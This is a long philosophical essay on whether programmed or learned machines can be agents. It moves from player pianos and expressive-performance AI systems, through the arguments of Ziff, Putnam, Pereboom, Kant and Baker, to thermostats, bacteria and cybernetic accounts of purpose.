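A roll-maker can slow the music with a ruler. If the paper moves at seven feet a minute, a beat takes up 0.7 inches at the faster tempo and 1.4 inches at the slower one, so she punches the holes farther and farther apart while the paper keeps the same speed. The music will slow in the same way in a drawing room and in a cathedral. Many player pianos also had a lever that let the person at the pedals change the speed of the paper, and if he used it, he did some of the slowing. Some firms made rolls from the playing of famous pianists. With these rolls, the pianist did the slowing in a studio, perhaps years earlier,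 just as the woman with the birthday greeting sent it on Sunday.

A programmer can use a general rule instead. Friberg and Sundberg (1999), in *Does music performance allude to locomotion?*, took theirs from people who were running and came to a stop. They filmed four professional dancers, and six experts in choreography and movement rated how beautifully each run ended. In the runs that the experts liked best, the dancers braked with roughly constant power, which means that they lost the same amount of kinetic energy every second. It follows that the cube of a runner's speed falls in a straight line with the distance she covers. The tempo at the end of recorded performances falls in a very similar way. Honing (2005) gives the rule as

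*v*(*x*) = (1 + (*w*^*q* − 1)*x*)^(1/*q*).

Here *v* is the tempo as a fraction of the starting tempo, and *x* is the position in the passage, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The final tempo, again as a fraction, is *w*, and *q* determines the shape of the curve. For the runners *q* was 3. In our example *w* is 0.5, and its cube is 0.125. Half-way through the passage, the cube of the tempo is midway between 1 and 0.125, at 0.5625. The cube root of that is about 0.83, so the tempo is about 99 beats a minute. A steady fall would have reached 90 by then, so most of the slowing comes late. Friberg and Sundberg played listeners endings with different values of *q*, and the listeners rated 2 and 3 highest.

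With this rule, a computer can work out when to play each note of a passage that its programmer has never seen. But Honing objects that the formula leaves out how many notes the passage has, what rhythm they make and how fast the piece is, all of which he thinks should matter. If there are only a few notes, for example, a listener may lose the beat, so a performer would do well to slow down less. Honing tested this on a computer model of how listeners keep track of a beat, and the model followed a slowing passage of six notes better than one of three notes. *The Kinematic Rubato Model as a Means of Studying Final Ritards* fits the same formula to recordings by famous pianists, whose endings differ in depth and curvature. The formula is a good way to describe what a pianist did, but somebody still has to choose the numbers for depth and curvature.

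The violinist adjusts her tempo without using numbers. She may slow down because the composer wrote *ritardando*, or because her teachers taught her to slow down before a final cadence, an example Montague gives. She watches the conductor, but she also hears that the flautist is running out of breath and moves on a little sooner. The hall echoes, so she waits for one chord to clear before playing the next. The orchestra may be playing at 99 beats a minute halfway through the piece tonight and at 95 tomorrow.

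In all three cases someone other than the performer may have decided that the music should slow down, but the cases differ in who decides how it slows down. The roll-maker fixes this permanently in the roll. Friberg and Sundberg chose the general shape of the slowing for the computer, and the violinist works it out with her colleagues as they play. But listening while playing cannot be all that makes her an agent, because since the 1980s engineers have built programs that follow a soloist through a microphone and adjust the accompaniment to fit.

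### Understanding a score

Perhaps the important difference is that a composer writes a score for people who can understand it, whereas a programmer writes a program to drive a mechanism. If a part has the word *dolce* (sweetly) over a phrase, the violinist has to know what counts as a sweet sound in that kind of music. Davies, quoted by Leech-Wilkinson, says that a score's instructions "can be understood only by the person aware of the conventions" for reading them. The player piano needs no conventions, because it sounds a note whenever air passes through the paper, whether through a punched hole or a tear.

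This difference between the violinist and the player piano is real, but some newer systems are harder to place. *RenCon 2025* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for programs that turn a written score into an expressive performance. One entry, VirtuosoNet, is a neural network that models timing and loudness for both single notes and phrases. It learned from human performances, and nobody wrote a rule for how far to stretch the notes before a cadence. It can therefore interpret the same sign in the score with different timing in different places, as a human player can.

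In that respect VirtuosoNet uses a score much as the violinist does. But she also knows that *dolce* is there for the sake of the listeners, and she can hear whether she has achieved it. VirtuosoNet produces a list of timings and loudnesses and never hears the piano. A learned system could in principle listen to its own playing and try again, which would bring it closer to her.

### Following a rule and conforming to it

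Philosophers since Kant have distinguished following a rule from merely conforming to it, and Ludwig Wittgenstein made rule-following a central topic of his later philosophy. To follow a rule is, roughly, to do what it requires because it requires it, and to count departures from it as mistakes. Planets conform to Kepler's laws but do not follow them in this sense. On this view, the violinist follows the composer's marking, while the player piano merely conforms to it.

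The stopping runners show why acting because of a rule is not enough to count as following it. The dancers conformed to the cube-root rule without knowing it, as many pianists had before Friberg and Sundberg wrote it down. The computer has the rule in its memory and slows down because of it. If following a rule meant only having it stored inside and behaving accordingly, the computer would be following this one and the pianists would not.

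The computer lacks the second part, the ability to count something as a mistake. If the programmer types 0.2 for *w* instead of 0.5, the music slows to 24 beats a minute, and nothing in the computer marks this as wrong. Saul Kripke made a similar point in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein: whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer meant it to do, so its physical states alone do not settle the matter. The violinist, however, can notice that she slowed down too early and do better the next night.

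Learned systems fall somewhere between the orchestral player and the player piano. In a 1954 essay, Wilfrid Sellars described behaviour that occurs because it fits a pattern, even though the creature doesn't have the pattern in mind. His example was the dance a honeybee uses to direct others to nectar. The bee doesn't intend to perform the whole dance, but she makes each turn because dances of that kind helped earlier bees survive. Training has a comparable effect on a network that plays the piano. It adjusts the network's parameters whenever the timing departs too far from that of human pianists, so past mistakes helped shape how the network plays.

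However, the researchers chose the human performances as the standard, and most such systems stop correcting themselves when training ends. The violinist can also criticise the standard. As Montague points out, a player who learned to slow down before every cadence may later be persuaded that the habit is wrong for music of a certain period. A system that could revise its standard for such a reason would be following a rule much as she does, but one that merely kept training would not, because somebody else would still decide what counted as an error.

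### Refusing, correcting and answering

A defender of the argument from initiative said earlier that the warehouse clerk could have refused her order. Musicians can also refuse. Wittgenstein refused to play what Ravel had written, and an orchestral player can decline a tour or walk out of a rehearsal, though she may lose her job. A player piano can jam, but that is not a refusal. VirtuosoNet cannot refuse either, because it can only produce performances.

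Some language models decline requests. Being trained to do so does not by itself count against their agency, for the reason Turing gave about teaching. But a refusal shows agency only if the system refuses for a reason, and it is hard to tell from one refusal whether it has a reason or only a habit.

A player can correct a misprint without rejecting the composer's plan. Suppose the violinist's part has a B natural where the rest of the orchestra has B flat. She pencils in a flat and plays that. She departs from the written notes to carry out the plan better, and she can do so only because she has some idea of what the composer wanted.

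Even experts can mistake an intended dissonance for an error. In the first movement of Beethoven's *Eroica* symphony, a horn enters with the main theme while the violins are still playing a different chord. Beethoven's pupil Ferdinand Ries, who was standing next to him at the first rehearsal, said that the player had miscounted. By his own account, Ries nearly got his ears boxed, because Beethoven had intended the clash. A learned system might be very good at noticing unlikely notes, but the horn's entry is also unlikely, so the system would probably make the same mistake as Ries. To do better, it would need some reason to think that this composer wanted a clash at this point. Many systems that perform from scores could not correct a misprint in any case. Zhang and colleagues describe one, ScorePerLockNAR, designed to stay completely faithful to the structure of the score, so it would presumably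 play the misprinted B natural.

Finally, a player can answer for what she did. If the conductor asks why she slowed down in bar 90, which is Anscombe's question "Why?", she can give her reason: she was waiting for the oboe. When the computer slows down too much, the conductor has to ask whoever typed in 0.2. With a learned system there may be nobody to ask, since nobody chose that timing. Researchers could attach a language model to produce an explanation, but they would then have to check whether it described the actual cause.

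To answer for something also means to take the consequences. The violinist may be embarrassed, or lose her place to someone who counts better. Correcting misprints therefore seems easier for a learned system than answering for a wrong note, because it requires understanding the plan but not having a stake in it. A system with nothing to lose could explain a wrong note and still not be answerable for it as she is.

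### Godlovitch's piano competition

The philosopher Stan Godlovitch argued against computer performers in *Musical Performance* (1998). *Musicians (Don't) Play Algorithms* (Sickinger, 2020) sets out Godlovitch's account and replies to it. For Godlovitch, a performance is more than its sound. It is an "agent-centered intentional enterprise", which requires a person who intentionally uses special skills to create a musical experience for attentive listeners.

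Godlovitch imagines a piano competition with blindfolded judges. The standard is high, and they award the prize to player number eight. When they take off their blindfolds, they discover that all the competitors were computer programs driving ordinary pianos. The judges are shocked and declare a mistrial. Godlovitch asks whether they have witnessed a musical performance at all.

His answer rests on what he calls personalism. We go to concerts for particular people, each with their own manner of playing, and we take their gestures as signs of what is going on in them. He thinks there can be no artistic merit if nothing "inside" the performer counts.

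A real scandal supports part of this. In 2007 it emerged that many of the recordings sold under the name of the English pianist Joyce Hatto were by other pianists. The recordings sounded the same as before, but people stopped praising Hatto for them, and some of the credit went to the pianists who had played them. Praise for a performance is therefore at least partly praise for what somebody did. The judges in Godlovitch's story could reasonably take back the prize if they had meant it for a pianist's skill at the keyboard.

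But the judges could take back the prize without concluding that nobody had performed. They might give it to the programmers, or decide that the contest was for human beings, as a marathon is. Personalism also fits soloists much better than it fits most musicians. A violinist at the back of her section tries not to stand out, and the audience knows as little about what is inside her as the judges knew about number eight. If performing required a manner that listeners could recognise, she would hardly be performing. Godlovitch's definition includes her because she plays intentionally and with skill. It would exclude the programs for lacking intention, but the story about the judges does not establish that they lack it.

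### The reply for robotic musicians

Sickinger agrees that the programs in the story fall short, because they have no bodies and the judges know nothing about how the programs arrived at what they played. But she thinks robots built since then meet many of the conditions. Her main example is Shimon, a four-armed marimba player that Gil Weinberg's group at Georgia Tech introduced in 2009. Its software breaks what the human players are playing into short phrases and recombines these with stored phrases by human musicians to produce a reply while the music is going on. It can sometimes interrupt the human player. Shimon nods to the beat and turns towards the other members of the band.

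Sickinger answers the objection that a machine has no feelings to express by arguing that performers do not need to transmit a feeling. Listeners can find music sad because its sounds and gestures affect their bodies, or because they imagine that it expresses a fictional person's sadness. This is plausible, since a violinist in a good mood can play a lament. But if listeners supply the meaning, a wind harp could also be expressive, even though it does not perform anything. This defence of robots therefore lowers the standard for performers in general.

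Shimon's replies to the other players are better evidence, because the robot determines what to play in them. Its designers wrote the procedure and supplied the stored phrases. As Sickinger says, a robot of this kind improvises on its algorithms but does not improvise the algorithms themselves. But jazz players also draw on phrases they have practised for years.

Sickinger also raises a doubt about her own case. If someone replaces Shimon's marimba with a flute, the robot can do nothing with it, whereas a human marimba player would at least get some noise out of it. So it may be better to think of the robot and the marimba together as one instrument, as we do with a player piano.

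In *Musical agency and collaboration in the digital age*, Roberts and Krueger defend a compromise about Spawn, a neural network that sings on Holly Herndon's 2019 album *Proto*. Herndon calls Spawn an ensemble member and holds that whoever reads a score interprets it, "human or inhuman". Roberts and Krueger think that this is not literally true but is useful make-believe, like treating a robot dog as a friendly pet. It helps Herndon respond to what Spawn produces and go in directions she would not otherwise have found.

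Roberts and Krueger deny that Spawn is literally a musical agent because it has no living body, feelings or projects, and cannot choose among its own outputs for their beauty. Herndon chooses what goes on the record. But they also say that a human musician may follow a score, submit her agency to the conductor and express very little. A tired violinist who feels nothing about the music all evening is still playing it, so lack of feeling cannot disqualify Spawn. Roberts and Krueger's better reason is that Spawn has no projects, whereas even the tired violinist wants to get through the concert and keep her job.

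### What listeners can tell

Researchers have since run contests much like Godlovitch's. *Algorithms can Mimic Human Piano Performance* (Canazza Targon, De Poli and Rodà, 2017) reports an experiment in which 172 participants, some of them expert pianists, heard seven recordings of music by Friedrich Kuhlau and rated how likely each was to be human. A person had played one, and algorithms had generated the other six, including a "mechanical" version and an "unmusical" one. The mechanical version got the lowest average rating, but the human performance's rating did not differ significantly from the others. Experts did no better than lay listeners, although musicians were more confident. The algorithms may have been good, but the participants may also have had too little information to judge, since a non-significant result does not establish that there is no difference.

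The 2025 contest that Zhang and colleagues describe had a different result. It took place that September at a conference in Daejeon, South Korea. A composer wrote a new piece for it, a theme with four variations in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin and Rachmaninoff. The teams had 48 hours to produce a performance with their systems. The pianist Hyeyoon Cho practised the piece for seven hours over five days and recorded it on a Disklavier, a piano that records and replays performances. The organisers then played her version and those of eight systems in random order, without names, and 48 audience members rated them out of 5.

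Cho scored 4.40. VirtuosoNet came next with 3.62, and Director Musices, which uses hand-written rules for timing, was third with 3.06. The lowest system scored 1.79. Thirty-six of the 48 listeners picked out the human performance, compared with about five expected from guessing. Most of the listeners were researchers in music technology or related fields, so a general audience might have done worse.

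Other recent tests disagree with one another. In a blind test reported in *Pianist Transformer* (2025), listeners ranked a learned system about level with a human pianist and rated it higher for rhythm, at 3.44 against 3.21. In *Peransformer* (2025), which recruited 60 participants, the human performances scored highest on every measure. But the researchers had excluded the answers of anyone who found a plain rendering of the score more expressive than the human one, which must have helped the humans. *Expressive Robotic Pianist* (2026) reports that listeners ranked a robot behind two human pianists, although the difference was not statistically significant among untrained listeners.

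Listeners' expectations also affect their judgments. In *Toward a musical Turing test for automatic music performance*, Rodà, De Poli and Canazza Targon (2015) found that listeners who knew a human was among the performers were less confident of their answers and used a narrower range of ratings than those who did not know.

Passing every such test would still not show that a system acts. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that tests of this kind reward imitation and equate being hard to tell from a human with being good. They are no better as tests of agency, because a player piano with a roll made from Cho's playing would pass as human every time. The audience in Daejeon heard her performance from a piano with nobody at the keyboard, and no one would credit the piano with her 4.40.

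The preparations for the concert show more about what the systems could do for themselves. Cho could hear the instrument as she recorded. Most of the teams could not try their files on it, so the organisers listened to the playback, adjusted the loudness for them and added some pedal to the files that had none. This may have affected the scores. VirtuosoNet had worked out the timing of a piece nobody had played before, but it relied on someone else to listen to the piano.

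## The philosophers' robot: does being programmed rule out acting?

VirtuosoNet can only produce performances, and AlphaGo can only play Go. It is easy to deny that such systems act, because they lack so much else that a person has. In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers made the question harder by imagining a robot that behaves in every way as a person does. It goes to work, complains about the weather, tells jokes and apologises for being late. Because its behaviour is as complex as a person's, anyone who denies that it really does these things has to appeal to what it is made of or how it came to behave as it does. The usual reason is that somebody programmed it.

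### Ziff's broken-down robot

The American philosopher Paul Ziff argued in *The Feelings of Robots* (1959) that no robot could feel tired or bored, however well it imitated someone who did. He thought that only living creatures can literally have feelings, and that a robot is a mechanism: "There could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one." Okamoto (2018) points out in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* that Ziff's argument does not depend on any particular technology.

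Feeling tired is not an action, so a robot without feelings might still act. Long (1994), in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel*, goes further and argues that inanimate mechanisms are incapable of genuinely active and purposive behaviour. If he is right, the robot never really apologises. But his argument would apply equally to a robot that nobody had programmed, such as one that a storm had assembled from scrap. The argument depends on what living things have and mechanisms lack, not on programming.

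The philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff in the same year. Smart argued that if the story in Genesis were literally true, Adam and Eve would be artefacts made by God, but nobody would conclude that they felt nothing.

Some of Ziff's other reasons do concern programming. He wrote that we can make a robot behave however we like. It could act like a tired man when it lifts a feather and not when it lifts a ton. He also held that a robot can no more mean what it says than a phonograph record can. He concluded that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them.

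### Whose joke is it?

Putnam (1964) took up these reasons in *Robots*. He imagined a robot, Oscar, who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological theory is true of both. Whatever Oscar is made of, his internal states are related to one another, to what he perceives and to what he does just as our beliefs, wishes and sensations are. He need not behave like any particular person, since two people with the same psychology also behave differently.

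According to the phonograph argument, a robot only "plays" behaviour, as a record plays music, so when we laugh at its joke, we are enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam agrees that this would be true of a robot whose brain was a library of routines, each of which the programmer had imagined in full. Ned Block later described such a machine in more detail. Its programmers have written a sensible reply to everything anyone might say, and it holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It could pass for a person, although its programmers would have thought of every joke it made.

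Oscar is different because he learns. Putnam imagines him as helpless at "birth" as a baby, and growing up among human beings. Suppose he one day makes a joke about the way a neighbour's dog barks. His programmer has never heard the dog. Putnam says she invented a system that could one day produce new jokes, and knowing all the psychological laws she built into it would help her little in predicting them. Turing had made much the same point about machines that learn.

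This is a good reply to the claim that the joke is the programmer's, but it doesn't show that the joke is Oscar's, because it could be nobody's. If a newspaper misprints "police force" as "police farce", its readers may laugh, but neither the typesetter nor the printing press has made a joke. To have made a joke, Oscar must have meant to be funny.

Putnam's robot Oscar has a state that does in him what the intention to be funny does in us. He waits for a pause, looks to see whether anyone laughs, and keeps quiet about the dog when the neighbour comes in. On the standard theory of action, the remaining question is whether this state is an intention or only resembles one. Putnam marks the same doubt by putting Oscar's "sensations" and "knowledge" in what he calls raised-eyebrow quotes. A system that only produces new and amusing sentences has a much weaker claim to be acting, even if its programmer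 could not have predicted them.

### Could a robot have a character of its own?

The second argument is that a robot has no real character of its own, because somebody could reprogram it at any time to do the opposite. If a surgeon gave a human being a new and completely fixed set of responses, the result would be a monster and no longer fully human.

Putnam replies with the case of a criminal whom a brain operation turns into a good citizen. If the man can still learn and develop, and might even become a criminal again, the surgeon has not created a monster. Being reprogrammed therefore need not mean losing all spontaneity. Oscar can be reprogrammed only to the extent that a human being can.

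Another, simpler reply is that we can't infer what a robot's character is now from what somebody could do to it. A surgeon might be able to make a generous woman stingy, but the money she gave away last year was still her gift.

Putnam's reply covers fewer robots than it may seem to because, unlike Oscar, most machines have software that anyone with the right password can replace in minutes. Suppose a household robot promises on Monday to water the tomatoes all summer, and on Tuesday its owner installs a new version that has no intention of doing so. The robot may have acted on Monday when it filled the watering can. But it could not carry out a plan that took all summer unless its owner let it, and nobody could rely on its promises. Easy reprogramming would therefore limit agency that depends on keeping to one's intentions over time, but it would not show that the robot never acts.

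### If we turned out to be artefacts

Putnam thinks both arguments share a worse defect. They rely on the facts that somebody made the robot and that it is a deterministic system whose behaviour the maker selected in advance. But human beings merely happen not to be like this. We might discover that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated everything we say. If the arguments were sound, we would then have to conclude that we had never been conscious, which is absurd. The arguments also don't apply to every robot, since a maker need not have anticipated everything a robot does.

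Putnam was writing about consciousness, but this reply applies to agency almost unchanged. If we made the same discovery tomorrow, the woman who scheduled a birthday greeting would still have scheduled it, and the warehouse clerk would still have found a haulier. We would have learned something surprising about where their plans came from, but they would still have had those plans and acted on them.

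Putnam's own conclusion carries over less well. He holds that the question of whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". In his view, until we decide whether to treat robots like Oscar as fellow members of our linguistic community, it is neither true nor false that they are conscious. He prefers to include them, because excluding them for having hard bodies seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Rogers Albritton, commenting on the paper at the same symposium, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote".

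With agency there is more to discover. We can find out whether Oscar chose his words or recited them, and whether he would have stopped if the neighbour had come in. Someone could reply that we would learn only how Oscar works, and would still have to decide whether to call it acting. Putnam might have agreed, since he says that whether a robot follows rules in the same sense as a man depends on whether it is conscious. But that is a claim about what acting requires, and it needs an argument beyond the fact that the robot has a program.

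### Designed and manipulated people

Philosophers of free will have since described human beings who resemble Putnam's artefacts. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. The world is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Diana knows the state and the laws. She assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will weigh his options, judge one best and take it, bringing about the event she wanted.

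Derk Pereboom, in *Living without Free Will* (2001), and later work, tells four stories about a Professor Plum, who kills a Ms. White for his own advantage:

- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum begins to reason, which makes his reasoning more selfish.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly.
- Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
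- Nobody designed or manipulated Plum, but he lives in a deterministic world, and his upbringing and circumstances led to the killing.

In each story Plum wants to kill White, approves of wanting it, and is someone who sometimes acts on moral reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not to blame in the first story. He finds no difference between one story and the next that could make Plum blameworthy, so he concludes that Plum is not to blame in the fourth either. If he is right, nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame for anything.

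Michael McKenna, who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism, goes through the stories in reverse. He argues that it is far from obvious that an ordinary man in a deterministic world is blameless. If no story differs from the next in a way that matters, it is not obvious that the man in the first story is blameless either.

But they are arguing about blame, and both assume that Plum kills White. Similarly, Ernie is the one who acts, even if Diana planned what he does. In an early version of the first story, the neuroscientists directly produced Plum's every state from moment to moment. Critics objected that he no longer seemed to be an agent, and Pereboom changed the story to meet this objection. So even people who would excuse Plum distinguish between influencing how a man reasons and doing all his reasoning for him.

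Much the same distinction applies to machines. If a pilot on the ground moves every flap of a drone, she is flying it. If she records the movements and the drone repeats them the next day, she has still decided every movement, as the roll-maker does for the player piano. But a designer who gives a robot certain tendencies and lets it work out what to do is more like the neuroscientists in Pereboom's second story, and one who trains it is more like Plum's family in the third.

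A critic could object that we accept Ernie and Plum as agents only because they are human. If Diana instead built Ernie from metal, with the same organisation and the same future, many people would be less sure that he acts. But she would have planned just as much, and the world would be just as deterministic, so neither can explain the added doubt. That doubt must be about the metal, or about whether anything made of it could feel, want or understand. It may be reasonable, but it is not about his having been programmed.

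### Kant's turnspit

Immanuel Kant would have said that this comparison makes Ernie look no better. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he attacks philosophers who call an action free as long as its causes are inside the agent. If a person's thoughts and desires follow from earlier causes, the chain of causes goes back to a time before the person was born. Such a will would have only "the freedom of a turnspit", a device for roasting meat that turned by itself once somebody had wound it up. Kant adds that a human being whose actions were all determined in this way would be like an automaton built by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. Even if the automaton could think, it would be deluded if it believed it was free.

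Kant therefore gives little support to anyone who wants to use determinism to separate machines from people. His comparison counts against a machine only if it also counts against a person whose choices have prior causes. Kant avoided applying it to people by holding that we can also regard ourselves as outside the order of cause and effect.

A *compatibilist*, who thinks that free action and determinism can both be real, will say Kant overlooks that a turnspit cannot respond to reasons. It keeps turning when the meat is burning, while a cook who smells smoke stops for a reason, even if earlier causes determined that she would. For a compatibilist, the important question about a machine is whether its program lets it recognise reasons and act on them. Some compatibilists also care about how an agent came to have its values, and object when somebody gives a person new values by bypassing her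 judgement. A new robot has no earlier values for its maker to override, just as Ernie had none. Replacing the values of a robot that had held its own for a long time would be more objectionable.

An *incompatibilist* thinks that determinism rules out free will. Incompatibilists who believe that people have free will must hold that some human choices are undetermined, and they can deny free will to any machine whose program fixes everything it does. But a program can leave some of what a machine does to chance. Robert Kane thinks that a choice can be free if chance plays a part while a person is torn between two sets of reasons. An engineer could connect a robot's deliberation to a truly random process, such as radioactive decay. Someone with Kane's view would then need a further reason to say that the robot's choice was not free. Timothy O'Connor and others who believe in a special power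 to initiate action can say that robots lack this power, but they would have to explain how people come to have it and why nobody could build something that had it.

Most incompatibilists are talking about free will or blame, and can allow that a determined being still acts. Helen Steward is an exception. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that an agent must be able to settle what happens at the time of acting, which is impossible if the past has already fixed it. On her view, a fully determined robot would not act, and neither would a fully determined person.

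In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) uses Kant's idea of two standpoints to defend machine agency. He defines an action as behaviour that we can explain both by its physical causes and by the reasons the agent gives for it. We can explain a mosquito's bite only by its physical causes. Hooker imagines a household robot whose owner knows its program well enough to deduce everything it will do. One day it leaves the dishes unwashed. When the owner asks why, it says its joints are beginning to rust and a mechanic has advised it to avoid water. Hooker thinks the owner can reasonably regard the robot as an agent if such conversations are routine.

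He is right that behaviour is no less an action for being predictable. A wife may know what her husband will order in a restaurant, but he still orders it. It does matter, however, whether the robot left the dishes because of the rust. If it had stopped because of a flat battery and then produced the story about the mechanic, the story would not be its reason, just as a wish for cream soda was not why Larry went to the barber. The owner knows the program, and so is unusually well placed to check why the robot stopped.

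### Baker's argument from the first person

Lynne Rudder Baker offered a different argument that computers cannot act. It does not depend on determinism or on who made the machine. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, sets it out in three premises:

1. To be an agent, a being must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

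It follows that machines are not agents. Baker takes the first premise to be true by definition. For the second, she relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to have and endorse a thought such as "I shall do A", whether or not one puts it into words.

Baker uses "irreducible" to mean that no name or description can replace the word "I" in such thoughts. She imagines a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory after kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He reads in the newspaper about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire, so he believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery, and reads at about the same time that J. Johnson's businesses have failed. He now believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. He can therefore hold either belief without the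 other, although both are about the same man.

The difference affects what he does. If the newspaper reported that J. Johnson had to appear in court on Friday, the man on the farm would read this with interest and go on feeding the sheep. He would set out for New York only if he realised that he was J. Johnson.

Baker defends the third premise by arguing that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because a program applies rules to information and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me". Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker also argues that "I" is just another name when a computer prints it. One could build a computer that correctly told itself apart from the computer next to it in third-person answers, but answered first-person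 questions as if it were the other computer. A person who says "I have heartburn", however, cannot be mistaken about whose heartburn she means. Baker compares a machine that scans itself to a self-defrosting refrigerator, for which there is no difference between defrosting itself and defrosting a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

Baker concludes that computers cannot engage in intentional behaviour of any kind, including lying, making promises and trying to avoid mistakes. However, she allows earlier in the paper that dogs do things intentionally, although they cannot form the thoughts that "full-fledged agency" requires. If dogs can do things intentionally without those thoughts, a machine's lack of them rules out, at most, the kind of intentional behaviour that people are capable of and dogs are not.

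### Cavemen, toy cars and Mars rovers

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) rejects the second premise. He prefers Davidson's account, which requires a desire and a belief but does not mention the word "I". He imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before he moved, the tiger would probably eat him.

This example is a little unfair to Baker, who says that an intention need not involve rehearsing a thought. Berkich's better point is that a belief can be about oneself without containing a concept of oneself. Thog must register that the tiger is coming towards him and not towards someone across the valley, but he can do this by seeing the tiger from where he stands. Baker later came to a similar view. Berkich reports that she distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and dogs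 have, from the robust one that only persons have. A dog that digs up a bone perceives the world from its own position and doesn't need to think of itself as "I" to do so.

Berkich also thinks that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that takes notched plastic disks, where whoever cuts the notches decides the car's route. But a machine can also get information from its own sensors, learn by trial and error, or run programs that other programs have written, as if the car could cut new notches when it met an obstacle. This is a good objection to the assumption that a machine has only the information its programmer gave it. It is less successful against the third premise, because Baker could reply that sensors only provide more facts, and that a machine could have any number of facts without having the thought "this is me".

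A better reason to doubt the third premise is that Baker assumes a machine would have to get from facts about somebody to thoughts about itself without already having any first-person beliefs. She also says that people cannot do this, so it is unclear why a machine should have to.

Suppose a hospital has ten delivery robots, and one of them has lost the record of its own number during a repair. All ten receive a message that robot 7 has a damaged wheel. The repaired robot is robot 7, but it stores the message and carries on down the corridor. A minute later its own wheel sensor detects the damage, and it stops. It already had the information that robot 7 was damaged, but it did not stop until the sensor supplied that information in another form. This is at least a simple version of Johnson's position on the sheep farm, and it is a distinction that Baker says no machine has.

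Baker could answer that the robot is only a more complicated refrigerator, since it is not conscious of itself. She may well be right. But then the perspective that machines lack is self-consciousness, and the second premise must mean that nobody can form an intention without it. The dog and the caveman make this hard to believe. The premise is much more plausible if it requires only a rudimentary perspective, but the delivery robot may have one. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, and it needs a strong version of that premise, which Baker herself later gave up.

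Rejecting her argument does not show that any machine has intentions. Berkich's example is Spirit and Opportunity, the rovers NASA landed on Mars in 2004. Mission control told a rover where to go, and it mapped the ground and compared routes around the obstacles. He calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort, and admits that someone still has to show that a machine can have beliefs and desires. Belief seems easier to show, since a rover's map of the rocks ahead can be accurate or inaccurate and changes the route it takes. Desire is harder to show. When Spirit got stuck in soft sand in 2009, engineers in California spent months trying to free it because they wanted it to move again. On Davidson's account, Spirit could have had intentions only if it wanted something too.

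## The thermostat and the bacterium: assigned purposes and own purposes

The engineers in California wanted to get Spirit out of the sand, but nothing suggests that the rover itself wanted to get out. It is hard to say what the rover lacked, because rovers and wanting are both complicated. Philosophers often approach the problem through two much simpler systems, a thermostat and a bacterium. Both respond to their surroundings in ways that tend to produce a particular result. Yet most people would say that the thermostat serves its owner's purpose, while a bacterium swimming towards sugar serves its own.

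### How they work

A traditional room thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so it bends as the temperature changes. Somebody turns a dial to 20 degrees, the *set point*, which determines how far the strip must bend to close an electrical contact. When the room cools to, say, 19.5 degrees, the contact closes and the boiler turns on. At 20.5 degrees, the strip has bent back far enough to open the contact, and the boiler turns off. The gap between the two temperatures stops the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds.

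Engineers call this *feedback* because the heat the thermostat switches on comes back to it as a change in its own temperature. The feedback is *negative* because it counteracts the change that triggered it. Positive feedback would keep heating a room that was already too hot.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in the gut and swims by using motors to rotate several thin filaments. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second, which biologists call a *run*. When some motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles* for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. The cell alternates between runs and tumbles even in plain water, so nothing outside has to set it going.

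The cell is too small to compare the sugar at its front with the sugar at its back, so it compares concentrations over time. When its receptors detect more sugar, a chemical signal that causes tumbling weakens and the run lasts longer. Meanwhile, a slower reaction alters the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. The receptors therefore carry a record of the concentration a few seconds ago, and the signal depends on how the present concentration differs from that record. Runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, so the cell gradually drifts the right way without steering. As Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* (2009), the bacterium has no information about where it is, only about whether something is increasing or decreasing.

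Neither the thermostat nor the bacterium needs much intelligence to do what it does, but they differ in whose purposes they serve. The thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees for the family living there, so if they move out and forget to turn off the heating, it will go on warming the empty house to no purpose. Sugar is food for the bacterium regardless of anyone else's interests.

### Purpose as feedback

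In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose without reference to what a system is made of. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

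"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. According to the paper, all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. A clock has a use, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition, so its behaviour is not purposeful. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully because signals from the ship correct its course.

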